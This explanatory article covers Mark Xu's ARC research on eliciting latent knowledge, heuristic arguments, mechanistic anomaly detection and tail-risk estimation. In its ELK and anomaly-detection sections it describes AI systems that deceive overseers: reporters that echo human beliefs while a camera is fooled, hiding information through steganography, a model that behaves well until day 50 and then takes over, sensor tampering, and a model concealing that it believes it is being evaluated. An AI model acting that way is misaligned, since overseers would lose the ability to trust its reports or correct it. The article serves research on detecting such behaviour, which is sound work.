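# Mark Xu's research at the Alignment Research Center: eliciting latent knowledge and heuristic arguments

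## Eliciting latent knowledge: the problem and the prize contest, 2021 to 2022

Mark Xu is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend. He did the work described here at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) described ARC to possible recruits when the center was about a year old and Christiano and Xu were still its only staff. They were mainly working on what they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of how to train a model to report information it holds internally, even where humans cannot check the answer.

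### Training on a loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, developers pick a loss, which is a formula for how far the network's outputs fall from the wanted outputs, and average it over a set of examples:

L(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over all training examples (x, y)

Here θ stands for all the weights, x for an input, y for the wanted output, f_θ(x) for the network's actual output, and ℓ for the error on one example. Gradient descent finds a small change to the weights that would lower L, makes that change, and repeats the process many times, without anyone writing down the rules that the finished network follows.

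A low loss therefore shows little more than that the outputs were good on the training examples. Two settings of the weights that produce the same outputs on every training example have the same L, even if they behave very differently on other inputs. Similarly, a pupil who has learned history and a pupil who has learned what the examiner believes about history get the same marks on every question where the examiner is right.

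### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem through a story about a diamond. The diamond's owner keeps it in a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for a person to operate, and so trains an AI to run the machinery. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that the camera would show next. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted footage scores well.

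Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond sitting safely on its pedestal. A sequence of actions that lets this happen scores as well as one that protects the diamond, because the footage looks just as good, and a strong enough search may find such a sequence. The owner can add cameras, but if the system is sophisticated enough, the owner will be competing with their own security AI to keep the cameras from being fooled.

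The predictor, though, got the footage right, which it could hardly have done without representing the screen somewhere in its calculations. In that sense, it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues looked for cases where something in the model's computation tracks a fact about the world and improves its predictions, but they did not formally define knowledge. To access this knowledge, the owner attaches a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in plain language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

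The reporter needs training data. The obvious plan is to let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including any clumsy attempts at tampering. People answer questions about these runs, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The owner hopes the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

To see how the plan could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagined a predictor that reasons with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which, used to calculate probabilities. The human judge reasons with a different, more familiar network. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, which could be in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. Two quite different reporters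 would then fit the data.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's, then answers by checking which points in space contain the diamond. The human simulator ignores most of the predictor's state and uses the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the predicted footage, a the actions and q the question. The direct translator computes T(z, q) and the human simulator computes H(v, a, q). The humans judged every training run correctly, so T(z, q) = H(v, a, q) = y, and both reporters have the same loss. With the screen in place, T gives "no, the diamond is gone" and H gives "yes, it is there".

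Human error makes the problem harder, because if the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and scores better than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues set that difficulty aside by assuming perfect labels, the most favorable case for any proposed method. But they required that a solution need only a little more computation than training the predictor alone.

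### The builder and the breaker

ARC worked on this problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder then says which reporter should emerge in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can respond that the breaker's world is inconsistent or that training would still find the good reporter. If neither response holds up, the builder has to start again.

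The breaker only has to show that the failure is possible and blatant, not that it is likely. A failure is blatant if the model understands the question, its answer is plainly false, and its own predictions rely on the fact that its answer contradicts. Christiano and colleagues granted that no real network is a tidy Bayesian network, but they thought it would be strange for a sound strategy to break just because the predictor was tidy, and they expected real networks to be harder if anything.

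They insisted on the worst case mostly because a method that relies on people being able to follow what an AI does may stop working soon after AI surpasses them, leaving little time to find another. Working on paper is also fast. However, the game rules out methods that might work well on the networks people actually train, and it doesn't show how often the failures found this way would happen.

Several rounds focused on improving the training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage with what actually happened. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that answers based on everything a human could in principle have noticed. AI assistants could also teach the labellers more science. But gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge far more easily than anything resembling science can explain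 them, so the strongest AI might still use facts that the best-informed human doesn't know.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

If data cannot separate the two reporters, perhaps their inner workings can. Instead of minimising the loss alone, training could minimise

L(θ) + λC(θ)

where C measures some property of the reporter and λ sets how much that property counts. Both reporters have the same L, so the one with the smaller C wins.

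One candidate for C is complexity. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of how a person thinks, whereas the direct translator needs only definitions of a few human concepts in the predictor's terms. Penalizing complexity therefore looks promising while the predictor is small. But the direct translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the size of the human simulator depends only on the human. If larger predictors represented a room first as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then as atoms, then as fields, the procedure for answering "how many people are in this room?" could get longer at each step, until simulating the human was simpler. Training a separate reporter for a single question only delays that point.

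Another candidate is computation time, which the breaker found harder to counter. The human simulator must run a person's whole chain of inference to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached. Looking things up may itself be slow in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, but the translator still reuses work that the simulator has to redo. The breaker replies that the inferences needed in training may be easy. If so, the simulator's running time is also a constant, and it will be faster than the translator when the predictor is big enough. Adding very hard puzzles may not help, because both reporters could be equally unable to solve a puzzle such as breaking an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, since a cleverly built dataset might still give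 the translator a lasting advantage.

A related idea was to penalise reporters for relying on the predictor's late calculations, since the theft happens before the camera records its aftermath. The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal. The predictor can then work out what the human will believe before it works out whether a theft occurs, so a reporter can avoid the penalty by reporting what the human will believe.

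None of the strategies worked in the worst case. The authors were still fairly hopeful. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

### The contest

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to take the builder's role by submitting proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a proposal that met the contest's standard, and $50,000 for one that was new to ARC and either promising enough or breakable only with a new idea. A large part of the purpose was to find people to hire. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC awarded $70,000 in total to eight of the 25 people who submitted an early batch of 30 proposals.

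Xu and Christiano judged the 197 proposals. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported in *ELK prize results* (2022). No prize reached the $50,000 maximum. Winning proposals got past every counterexample ARC had listed so far, which is well short of solving the problem. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered.

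Many contestants began with two worlds that produce identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so they proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick any world that fits the footage, so its answers can vary without reflecting what happened to the diamond. Others hoped to recognise the human simulator by its usefulness for predicting people. The breaker's counterexample was a human simulator so scrambled that no other model could use its parts.

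A family of proposals that was harder to break rewarded reporters for being useful to another AI. In the most common version, a second model reads the reporter's answers and tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an output. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is steganography, hiding information in its choice of words. Contestants responded by removing the reporter's control over phrasing and requiring its answers to be consistent with one another. The breaker then had to assume that everything the human can see still leaves some facts undetermined, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The reporter could invent those facts and use them as a code. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and paid prizes for proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

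Some entries relied on continuity, penalising reporters whose answers flip suddenly between similar cases. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the camera. The direct translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, while the human simulator's flip abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". But a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the predictor's state but describes a very different world. In that case, the direct translator's answers would flip suddenly too.

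Another family trained a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that honesty, once learned, would be cheaper to update than to abandon. This fails if a stronger predictor develops a second and quite different way of modelling the world, because the reporter then needs a whole new translation at once, and simulating the human may be the cheaper addition. Contestants also proposed:

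- limiting how much of the predictor's state the reporter may read, which fails because belief may take less information to determine than truth;
- compressing that state before the reporter sees it, which fails if the best compression is a summary of what a human would believe;
- altering the predictor's state to make the reporter give a different answer, then checking whether its other answers change sensibly, which a reporter can pass by treating the alteration as a coded instruction;
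- letting the predictor hand work to a model of human reasoning, which it could exploit by describing an imaginary computer in the corner of the room that happens to be running the calculation it needs.

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. Many of the failures might never occur if large networks represent diamonds and cameras in ways that are easy to read off, but the game was not designed to test whether networks do this.

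### Objections to the verdicts

Several commenters on the results disputed the judging. One pointed out that scrambling a program beyond all use takes an enormous amount of computation with known methods. By one published estimate, scrambling a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years. ARC's side replied that the extra computation is in principle only a constant factor, while the gap between simulating and translating can be as large as the breaker likes. The commenter accepted this as a worst-case argument but still expected that in practice one network could learn to read what another had learned to write. ARC's side conceded some of that but said the proposals also needed unscrambling a reporter to be simpler than getting from a human simulator to a direct translator.

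A longer exchange concerned a proposal to run the reporter backwards. Train a model to generate the predictor's state z from a question Q and an answer A, and then choose the answer that makes the observed state most probable, using Bayes' rule:

P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

The proposer argued that going from "diamond" to a representation of a diamond is the shortest route, and that generating all the worlds in which a human would say "diamond" takes extra work. ARC's side found this more promising than the versions that steganography breaks. It then sketched a generator that relies on the human's answer only until it finds signs of hidden tampering. The proposer replied that nothing in training would reward such behaviour, but later withdrew the objection. ARC's side said its sketch was not yet formal.

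Someone else asked whether it might be easier to train many reporters and pick out the honest one afterwards. This would be difficult because there are exponentially many variants of the human simulator, each more likely to emerge than the direct translator, so an honest reporter would not stand out from the rest.

Xu wrote in the same thread that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not run into any core obstruction, and he gave a full worst-case solution "maybe 1/3rd chance". He did not expect ARC to relax the problem until a counterexample showed a fundamental reason why it could not be solved. One commenter thought this was a mistake, arguing that training data always leaves many models possible, so choosing among them requires an assumption about the model's structure, and a method that must work for every possible model cannot make one. The game's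 record somewhat supports this argument, since one penalty after another failed once the breaker could choose the predictor freely. But ARC was looking for a property that honest reporters have in every such case, and failing to find one in a year is weak evidence that none exists. Later in 2022 ARC moved to heuristic arguments, a way of estimating quantities without proving them, which it then called central to its approach to ELK.

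### Reading hidden knowledge in practice

Researchers who work with real models have made progress by dropping the worst-case requirement. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained pairs of language models to put activations into words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One model turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them jointly for an accurate reconstruction. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which that model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and other methods corroborated the finding. In a separate test on a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators equipped with the tool outperformed the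 baselines.

This is close to the contest's scheme of rewarding a reporter for helping another model reconstruct activations, and in principle it has the same weakness. A description could carry information in its wording while telling the reader something false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledged that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful explanations. They defend the method on the grounds that the descriptions grew more informative over training in three Claude models, and that findings held up when checked in other ways. Those checks are possible because someone planted the misalignment or can test for it independently. ELK is the problem of finding a method that works when nobody can do either, however training shaped the model.

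The need for such tools has grown because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The update explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from fully explaining networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Lindsey argued that the increase in unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and deploy white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations instead of reading what it writes. Anthropic does not yet consider such methods reliable enough to serve as a primary safeguard, though they can help to find problems that reading the output would miss.

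## Heuristic arguments: estimating a quantity without proving it, from 2022

The game between builder and breaker left ARC with two reporters that give the same answers for different reasons. Telling them apart requires an explanation of why a network produces its output, ideally one that a computer could check, since the network may be too complicated for people to follow. This need led Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu (2022) to ask, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, what rules govern arguments that give a good estimate of a quantity without proving anything about it.

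### Between proof and sampling

Developers mostly learn about a network by running it on many examples. This works badly for rare events, since distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples. It also reveals little about inputs unlike the ones sampled. Even when sampling gives the right number, it doesn't explain why the number is right. The same samples would give the same estimate if someone made the program unreadable without changing its outputs.

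A short proof tends to explain why a result is true, because it has to use the structure that makes it true. But a proof must also rule out every other pattern that might make the result false, and Christiano and colleagues doubted that anyone should expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small networks. A heuristic argument would still derive its conclusion step by step, but without certainty. They hoped such arguments could expose camera tampering like that in the vault story by showing why a model predicts the footage it does. When Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about the paper, the stated hope was to define "mechanistic anomalies", outputs that arise for an unusual reason.

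### Twin primes below one million

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To estimate how many there are below one million, start from the prime number theorem, by which a number near x is prime with probability of about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that x and x + 2 are both prime is far harder to calculate. In the absence of any information about how the two events are related, the default is to multiply:

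P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln x × 1/ln x = 1/ln² x

This default is the presumption of independence. Adding up 1/ln² x over all x below one million gives about 6,250 pairs. (The paper uses the cruder 1/ln N for every number up to N, which would give about 5,240.)

The two events are in fact related. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Odd primes lower the estimate. The probability that 3 divides neither of two unrelated numbers is (2/3)² = 4/9. For x and x + 2 it is only 1/3, because 3 never divides both and so divides one of them in two cases out of three. The estimate should therefore be multiplied by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4, and for any odd prime p the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)².

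| Divisibility taken into account | New factor | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 6,250 |
| by 2 | 2 | 12,500 |
| by 3 as well | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| by 5 as well | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| by 7 as well | 35/36 | 8,540 |
| by every prime | 1.32 in total | 8,250 |

The true count is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1% too high. The first correction was valid but made the estimate less accurate.

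An overlooked relation can also make an estimate completely wrong. The same multiplication predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even. Fermat's last theorem is a subtler case. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. If nth powers were scattered at random, the probability of a solution for n = 4 would be about 2.8% before any corrections. For n = 3, there would be about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but there are none. An algebraic identity turns any solution for n = 3 into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, which changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

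So a heuristic probability of 100% accounts only for bad luck, not for the chance that someone will find a new consideration. Still, the method has a good record. It predicts that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has positive integer solutions. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988. Christiano and colleagues looked at Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated from a sample that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking this figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they could have accepted bad arguments for conclusions they already believed.

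### The heuristic estimator

They wanted a standard resembling a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a purported proof establishes a given statement. A heuristic estimator, written Ẽ, takes an expression X that defines a number and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, which are found separately, and returns an estimate Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). Unlike a verifier, it always returns an answer, even with no arguments. It needs a set because one argument can overturn another, whereas a single proof is enough to establish a statement.

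Leaving the arguments out of the notation where they don't change, the paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y).
- For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X from falling below 0, whatever other arguments come with it.
- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate alone.
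- So does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

The properties concerning irrelevance and independence are informal, since nobody had defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". But even the formal properties rule out some natural estimators, such as one that returns the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds anyone has proved. If A and B are each 0 or 1, and their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them, this estimator gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The estimates add up to 2, although the four products always add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

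### Cumulant propagation

Their own best attempt estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which is a calculation built from additions and multiplications. The inputs z₁, z₂, … are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

The crudest method moves through the circuit one operation at a time and estimates the mean of each intermediate value. For an addition, it adds the means, which introduces no new error. For a multiplication, it assumes E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], which can be badly wrong. For example, z₁ has mean 0, so the method estimates the mean of z₁² as 0, when it is actually 1.

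The remedy is to track covariance as well, which measures how far two quantities vary together:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Take the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). The two factors have means 0 and 1, so independence gives an average output of 0. But z₂ appears in both factors and gives them a covariance of 1, which corrects the estimate to 1, the exact answer. With three quantities there is one more term:

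E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z)

Here κ(X, Y, Z) is a joint cumulant, the part of the three-way average that means and covariances don't account for. The mean is the first cumulant and the covariance is the second. The average of a product of n quantities is a sum over every way of dividing them into groups, where each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. A joint cumulant is zero whenever some of its quantities are independent of the rest, so zero is a natural default for any cumulant that nobody has computed. For three quantities, this amounts to assuming that they are jointly normal.

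In this system, an argument is a list of cumulants worth tracking. The algorithm combines arguments by tracking every cumulant on any of the lists and setting the rest to zero. If the lists are well chosen, this can reduce an exponentially long calculation to a manageable one. Christiano and colleagues found that tracking more cumulants kept improving the estimates in practice, though they reported no experiments.

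The method fails on one of the six properties, respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9, and nobody has tracked the covariance of X with Z. Setting it to zero gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

and the average of a square cannot be negative. If X and Z both follow Y closely, they must also follow each other, so zero was a bad guess. A better one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which comes from choosing the distribution with the most randomness that still fits the known covariances, and raises the estimate to 0.42. But for higher cumulants such a distribution may not exist, or may take exponentially long to find. Replacing negative estimates with zero would throw away what the arguments had contributed, and would break linearity too.

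### Selected arguments

A valid argument can make an estimate worse, so someone who chooses which arguments to present can bias the estimate. For example, X might be a sum of many terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If that person presents calculations of only the terms that equal −1, the estimate will be far too low even though every calculation is correct.

Christiano and colleagues constructed a case where the obvious defence, letting a second party argue the other side, fails. Each term of an infinite sum is 2 with probability 1/3 or −1 with probability 2/3, multiplied by a weight, and the weights shrink just fast enough for the total to be finite. Two debaters take turns revealing terms, one to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. The debater raising it has larger terms to reveal, so the estimate grows without limit. Proved upper and lower bounds don't guarantee convergence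 either, because for another quantity the estimate can swing between −1 and 1 forever.

A full solution would have to account for how someone chose the arguments, which the definition of an estimator leaves out. The authors believed that only badly behaved quantities cause this problem. They wrote that if it also affected ordinary quantities, it would call the whole project into question.

### Errors that nobody can predict

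The six properties still did not constrain estimators enough. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), contains an estimator for logical circuits that is linear and respects proofs, but its estimates shift when someone adds an uninformative argument. Xu, Neyman and Christiano therefore looked for a further requirement, joined by Jacob Hilton of ARC and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton et al., 2024) starts from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, just as a person who knows that tomorrow's evidence will raise their estimate should raise it today.

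Their example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value, 78. Before seeing the first proof, one should expect the next estimate to average 90, because the proof could raise or lower it.

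Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. Iterated estimation requires that, for any smaller set Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In words, the best guess at what the estimate will be after more arguments is the present estimate. Error orthogonality requires that, for any expressions X and Y and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

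The first factor is the error in estimating Y. If this error tended to be positive when the estimate of X was high, adding a multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y. But the estimate of Y should already have used that information. Π must contain Π₁ for this reasoning to work. If X is the first digit, and the estimate of X uses the proof of that digit while the estimate of Y does not, then the error in estimating Y is predictable from the estimate of X.

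Both conditions are appealing but hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating expressions of the form G(Y | Π) as a special case, which would defeat the condition's purpose. The conditions also concern G applied to its own code, so they don't help decide what G should return for a simple sum or product.

Christiano and colleagues then tried replacing the outer estimate with an ordinary average over a known distribution of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if its errors are uncorrelated with X:

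E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

Linear regression achieves this for any list of predictors, which suggested a general way to merge arguments. However, the regression requires the correlations between the predictors. The paper shows that calculating these correlations, even for two predictors of the average product of jointly normal variables, can be #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Estimating the correlations by sampling works but can take exponentially long when two predictors nearly coincide.

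A second test was to estimate the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row and column gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Three quick estimates use the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. Combining them by regression is accurate, but can give a negative estimate for a matrix with no negative entries. A more natural way to combine them is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the whole-matrix estimate. This avoids the negative estimates but isn't accurate in the required sense. The choice of distribution was also arbitrary. The authors concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute for the two original conditions, and they had no formal property to propose that satisfied them.

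The researchers also hadn't solved the problem of selected arguments. This matters for neural networks because ARC hoped to find arguments by gradient descent, which selects for whatever its objective rewards. One suggestion was to penalise each computation in an argument. This would favour short explanations over exhaustive calculation, but a selected argument could still lead to a wrong estimate.

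### Does every regularity have an explanation?

ARC's plan assumes that there are explanations to find. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues conjectured that every true mathematical statement has a heuristic argument that makes it plausible. They cited Chebyshev's 1853 observation that, up to almost any limit, more primes leave remainder 3 than remainder 1 when divided by 4. This pattern has a heuristic explanation, though they believed that mathematicians took many decades to recognise it. They judged that most well-studied regularities have had an adequate heuristic explanation, including many that nobody could prove.

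The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar idea in 2023 as the no-coincidence principle, by which any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there ought to be something one could say to make that unsurprising. Neyman stated a version precise enough to be true or false in 2025, in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs. Let C be such a circuit, with 3n bits in and 3n bits out, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, running in polynomial time, that reads C and a string of advice π, such that:

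- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if C scrambles its inputs like a random permutation, each has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

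(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

which for n = 10 is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some structure that a short string can point out.

Neyman first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could recognise those without an explanation by trying a few inputs, and many random circuits are constant anyway. Reversible circuits seem to avoid both problems.

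The case for the conjecture rests mainly on the same intuition as Gowers's principle. In discussing the post, Hilton pointed out that not every coincidence needs a reason. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. But for large n, chance alone should produce no circuits with property P, because the number of circuits of any given polynomial size is only exponential in that size, while the chance of P shrinks doubly exponentially. This argument assumes that random reversible circuits behave enough like random permutations, and Hilton said ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if they did not.

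One reason to doubt the conjecture is that it is close to a claim most complexity theorists reject. With 100% in place of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would give every unsatisfiable logical formula a short certificate that it has no solution. This is because any formula can be turned into a reversible circuit that has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The 99% version avoids this equivalence because V may wrongly accept circuits with unusual structure, as long as they are rare among random circuits. That makes the conjecture easier to believe, but it also means that V's acceptance is not always a good explanation. Neyman thought the conjecture was more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason.

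He also expected that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nothing seems able to rule out a circuit that has property P by sheer luck. Researchers he spoke to disagreed about the underlying intuition. A later post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. This makes the exact figure of 99% less important, but gives no independent reason to think the conjecture is true.

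The surprising property of a trained neural network is that its loss is far lower than a random network's. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false. Even if the conjecture is true, ARC still has to find the explanations, because the conjecture guarantees that they exist but gives no method for finding them.

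## Using explanations to catch abnormal and rare behaviour, 2023 to 2025

ARC had two uses in mind for explanations of neural networks. One was mechanistic anomaly detection, which would detect when a model produces a familiar output for an unusual reason. The other was tail risk estimation, which would quantify the risk of catastrophes too rare to appear in testing.

### The normal reason

In July 2023, Xu explained anomaly detection to Filan with the example of a factory. Its owner may not know what a faulty widget looks like, but if most widgets are good, discarding those with unusual measurements will remove many of the bad ones. An AI that hacks every camera defeats this approach because all the measurements look normal, so Xu proposed looking for unusual reasoning instead.

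The procedure starts with a set of inputs on which people are confident that the model behaved well (the trusted data) and a formal explanation of why it did. For each new input, a detector checks whether the same explanation accounts for the model's output. If it doesn't, people can take the model offline and retrain it.

Detecting when the usual explanation for a predictor's output no longer applies would solve ELK without a reporter to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. On the trusted data, the predictor expects footage of the diamond because the diamond is in the vault, and that explanation fails once a thief has put up a screen. ARC had outlined this approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Xu. He hoped it would also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while it detects signs of training and differently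 once they are gone.

Filan asked about a model that checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50. If training ends on day 40, the model seems to reason the same way throughout. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include that the check always returned a date before day 50. On day 50 this is no longer true, so the detector raises an alarm, even if nobody can tell what the model is about to do.

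The same rule would raise an alarm when a model trained in 2023 first sees the year 2024. Xu thought this was tolerable if new inputs come from the same distribution as the trusted data. With a million trusted examples, a mechanism absent from all of them should appear only about once in a million inputs, and people can inspect each case. But a useful AI must also respond to events unlike any in its training. Filan pointed out that a description of reasoning general enough to cover learning a new board game might also cover waiting for a chance to seize power. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

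Xu responded by narrowing the question to whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. The diamond should still be in the vault, but it can be there for any reason. For example, if the devil appeared and the AI could keep the diamond only by beating him at chess, it shouldn't matter that the plan is new.

To make this precise, he imagined a camera and a scale that each report a diamond half the time in the trusted data. If they were unrelated, both would report one a quarter of the time. In fact both do so half the time, and the difference needs explaining:

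P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4

The explanation is that a real diamond sets off both sensors. Each sensor also misfires occasionally. If each misfires independently one time in a thousand, both misfire together one time in a million, so an explanation that ignores double misfires loses almost no accuracy on the trusted data.

For a new action, the detector looks for a set of mechanisms that explains 99.9% of the model's behaviour on trusted data and explains each sensor's report separately, but doesn't imply that both sensors report a diamond. If the AI built a wall against a robber, no such set exists, because the link from a real diamond to both sensors is too important to omit. If the AI tampered with each sensor, one does exist, because the explanation can still leave out double misfires. This requires a kind of explanation that can imply each sensor is on without automatically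 implying that both are, even though the second follows logically from the first.

Xu gave the example of five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall, the fourth switches on one sensor and the fifth switches on the other. Pulling the last two levers is the cheapest way to get two good readings, at $2, but it leaves the diamond unprotected. The test should reject that plan and accept the $3 wall.

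Filan wondered whether a competent AI's wish to have both sensors on could count as a single mechanism behind both readings. Xu thought an explanation would have to include the actual steps, which still involve tampering with each sensor, but he found this area confusing. He also didn't know how to show that the trusted data was clean if the AI had been trying to make things look good all along. Filan also worried that a helpful AI would keep improving the sensors, for example by keeping human observers healthy, which would change how their readings are related. Xu suggested making such changes slowly and collecting new trusted data after each one.

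He considered it most likely that the whole approach would fail. If it worked at all, he expected it to handle new situations as well as familiar ones. Early experiments had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors on models' internal features to flag test inputs that differed substantially from the training environment. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

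### Catastrophes too rare to sample

In September 2024, Xu described a problem with a clearer measure of success, based on joint work with seven colleagues. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines an engineering assistant M that suggests an action M(x) for each project description x. A catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. Given a distribution D of inputs, the task is to estimate

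P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D

The detector might be a weaker but trusted AI with plenty of time to examine each action, question M about it and run experiments. It would be too slow to check every action once M is in use. D could be the process that a red team (a group that tries to make the model misbehave) uses to generate inputs. Even if the team never finds a catastrophic input, its process may have a small probability of producing one.

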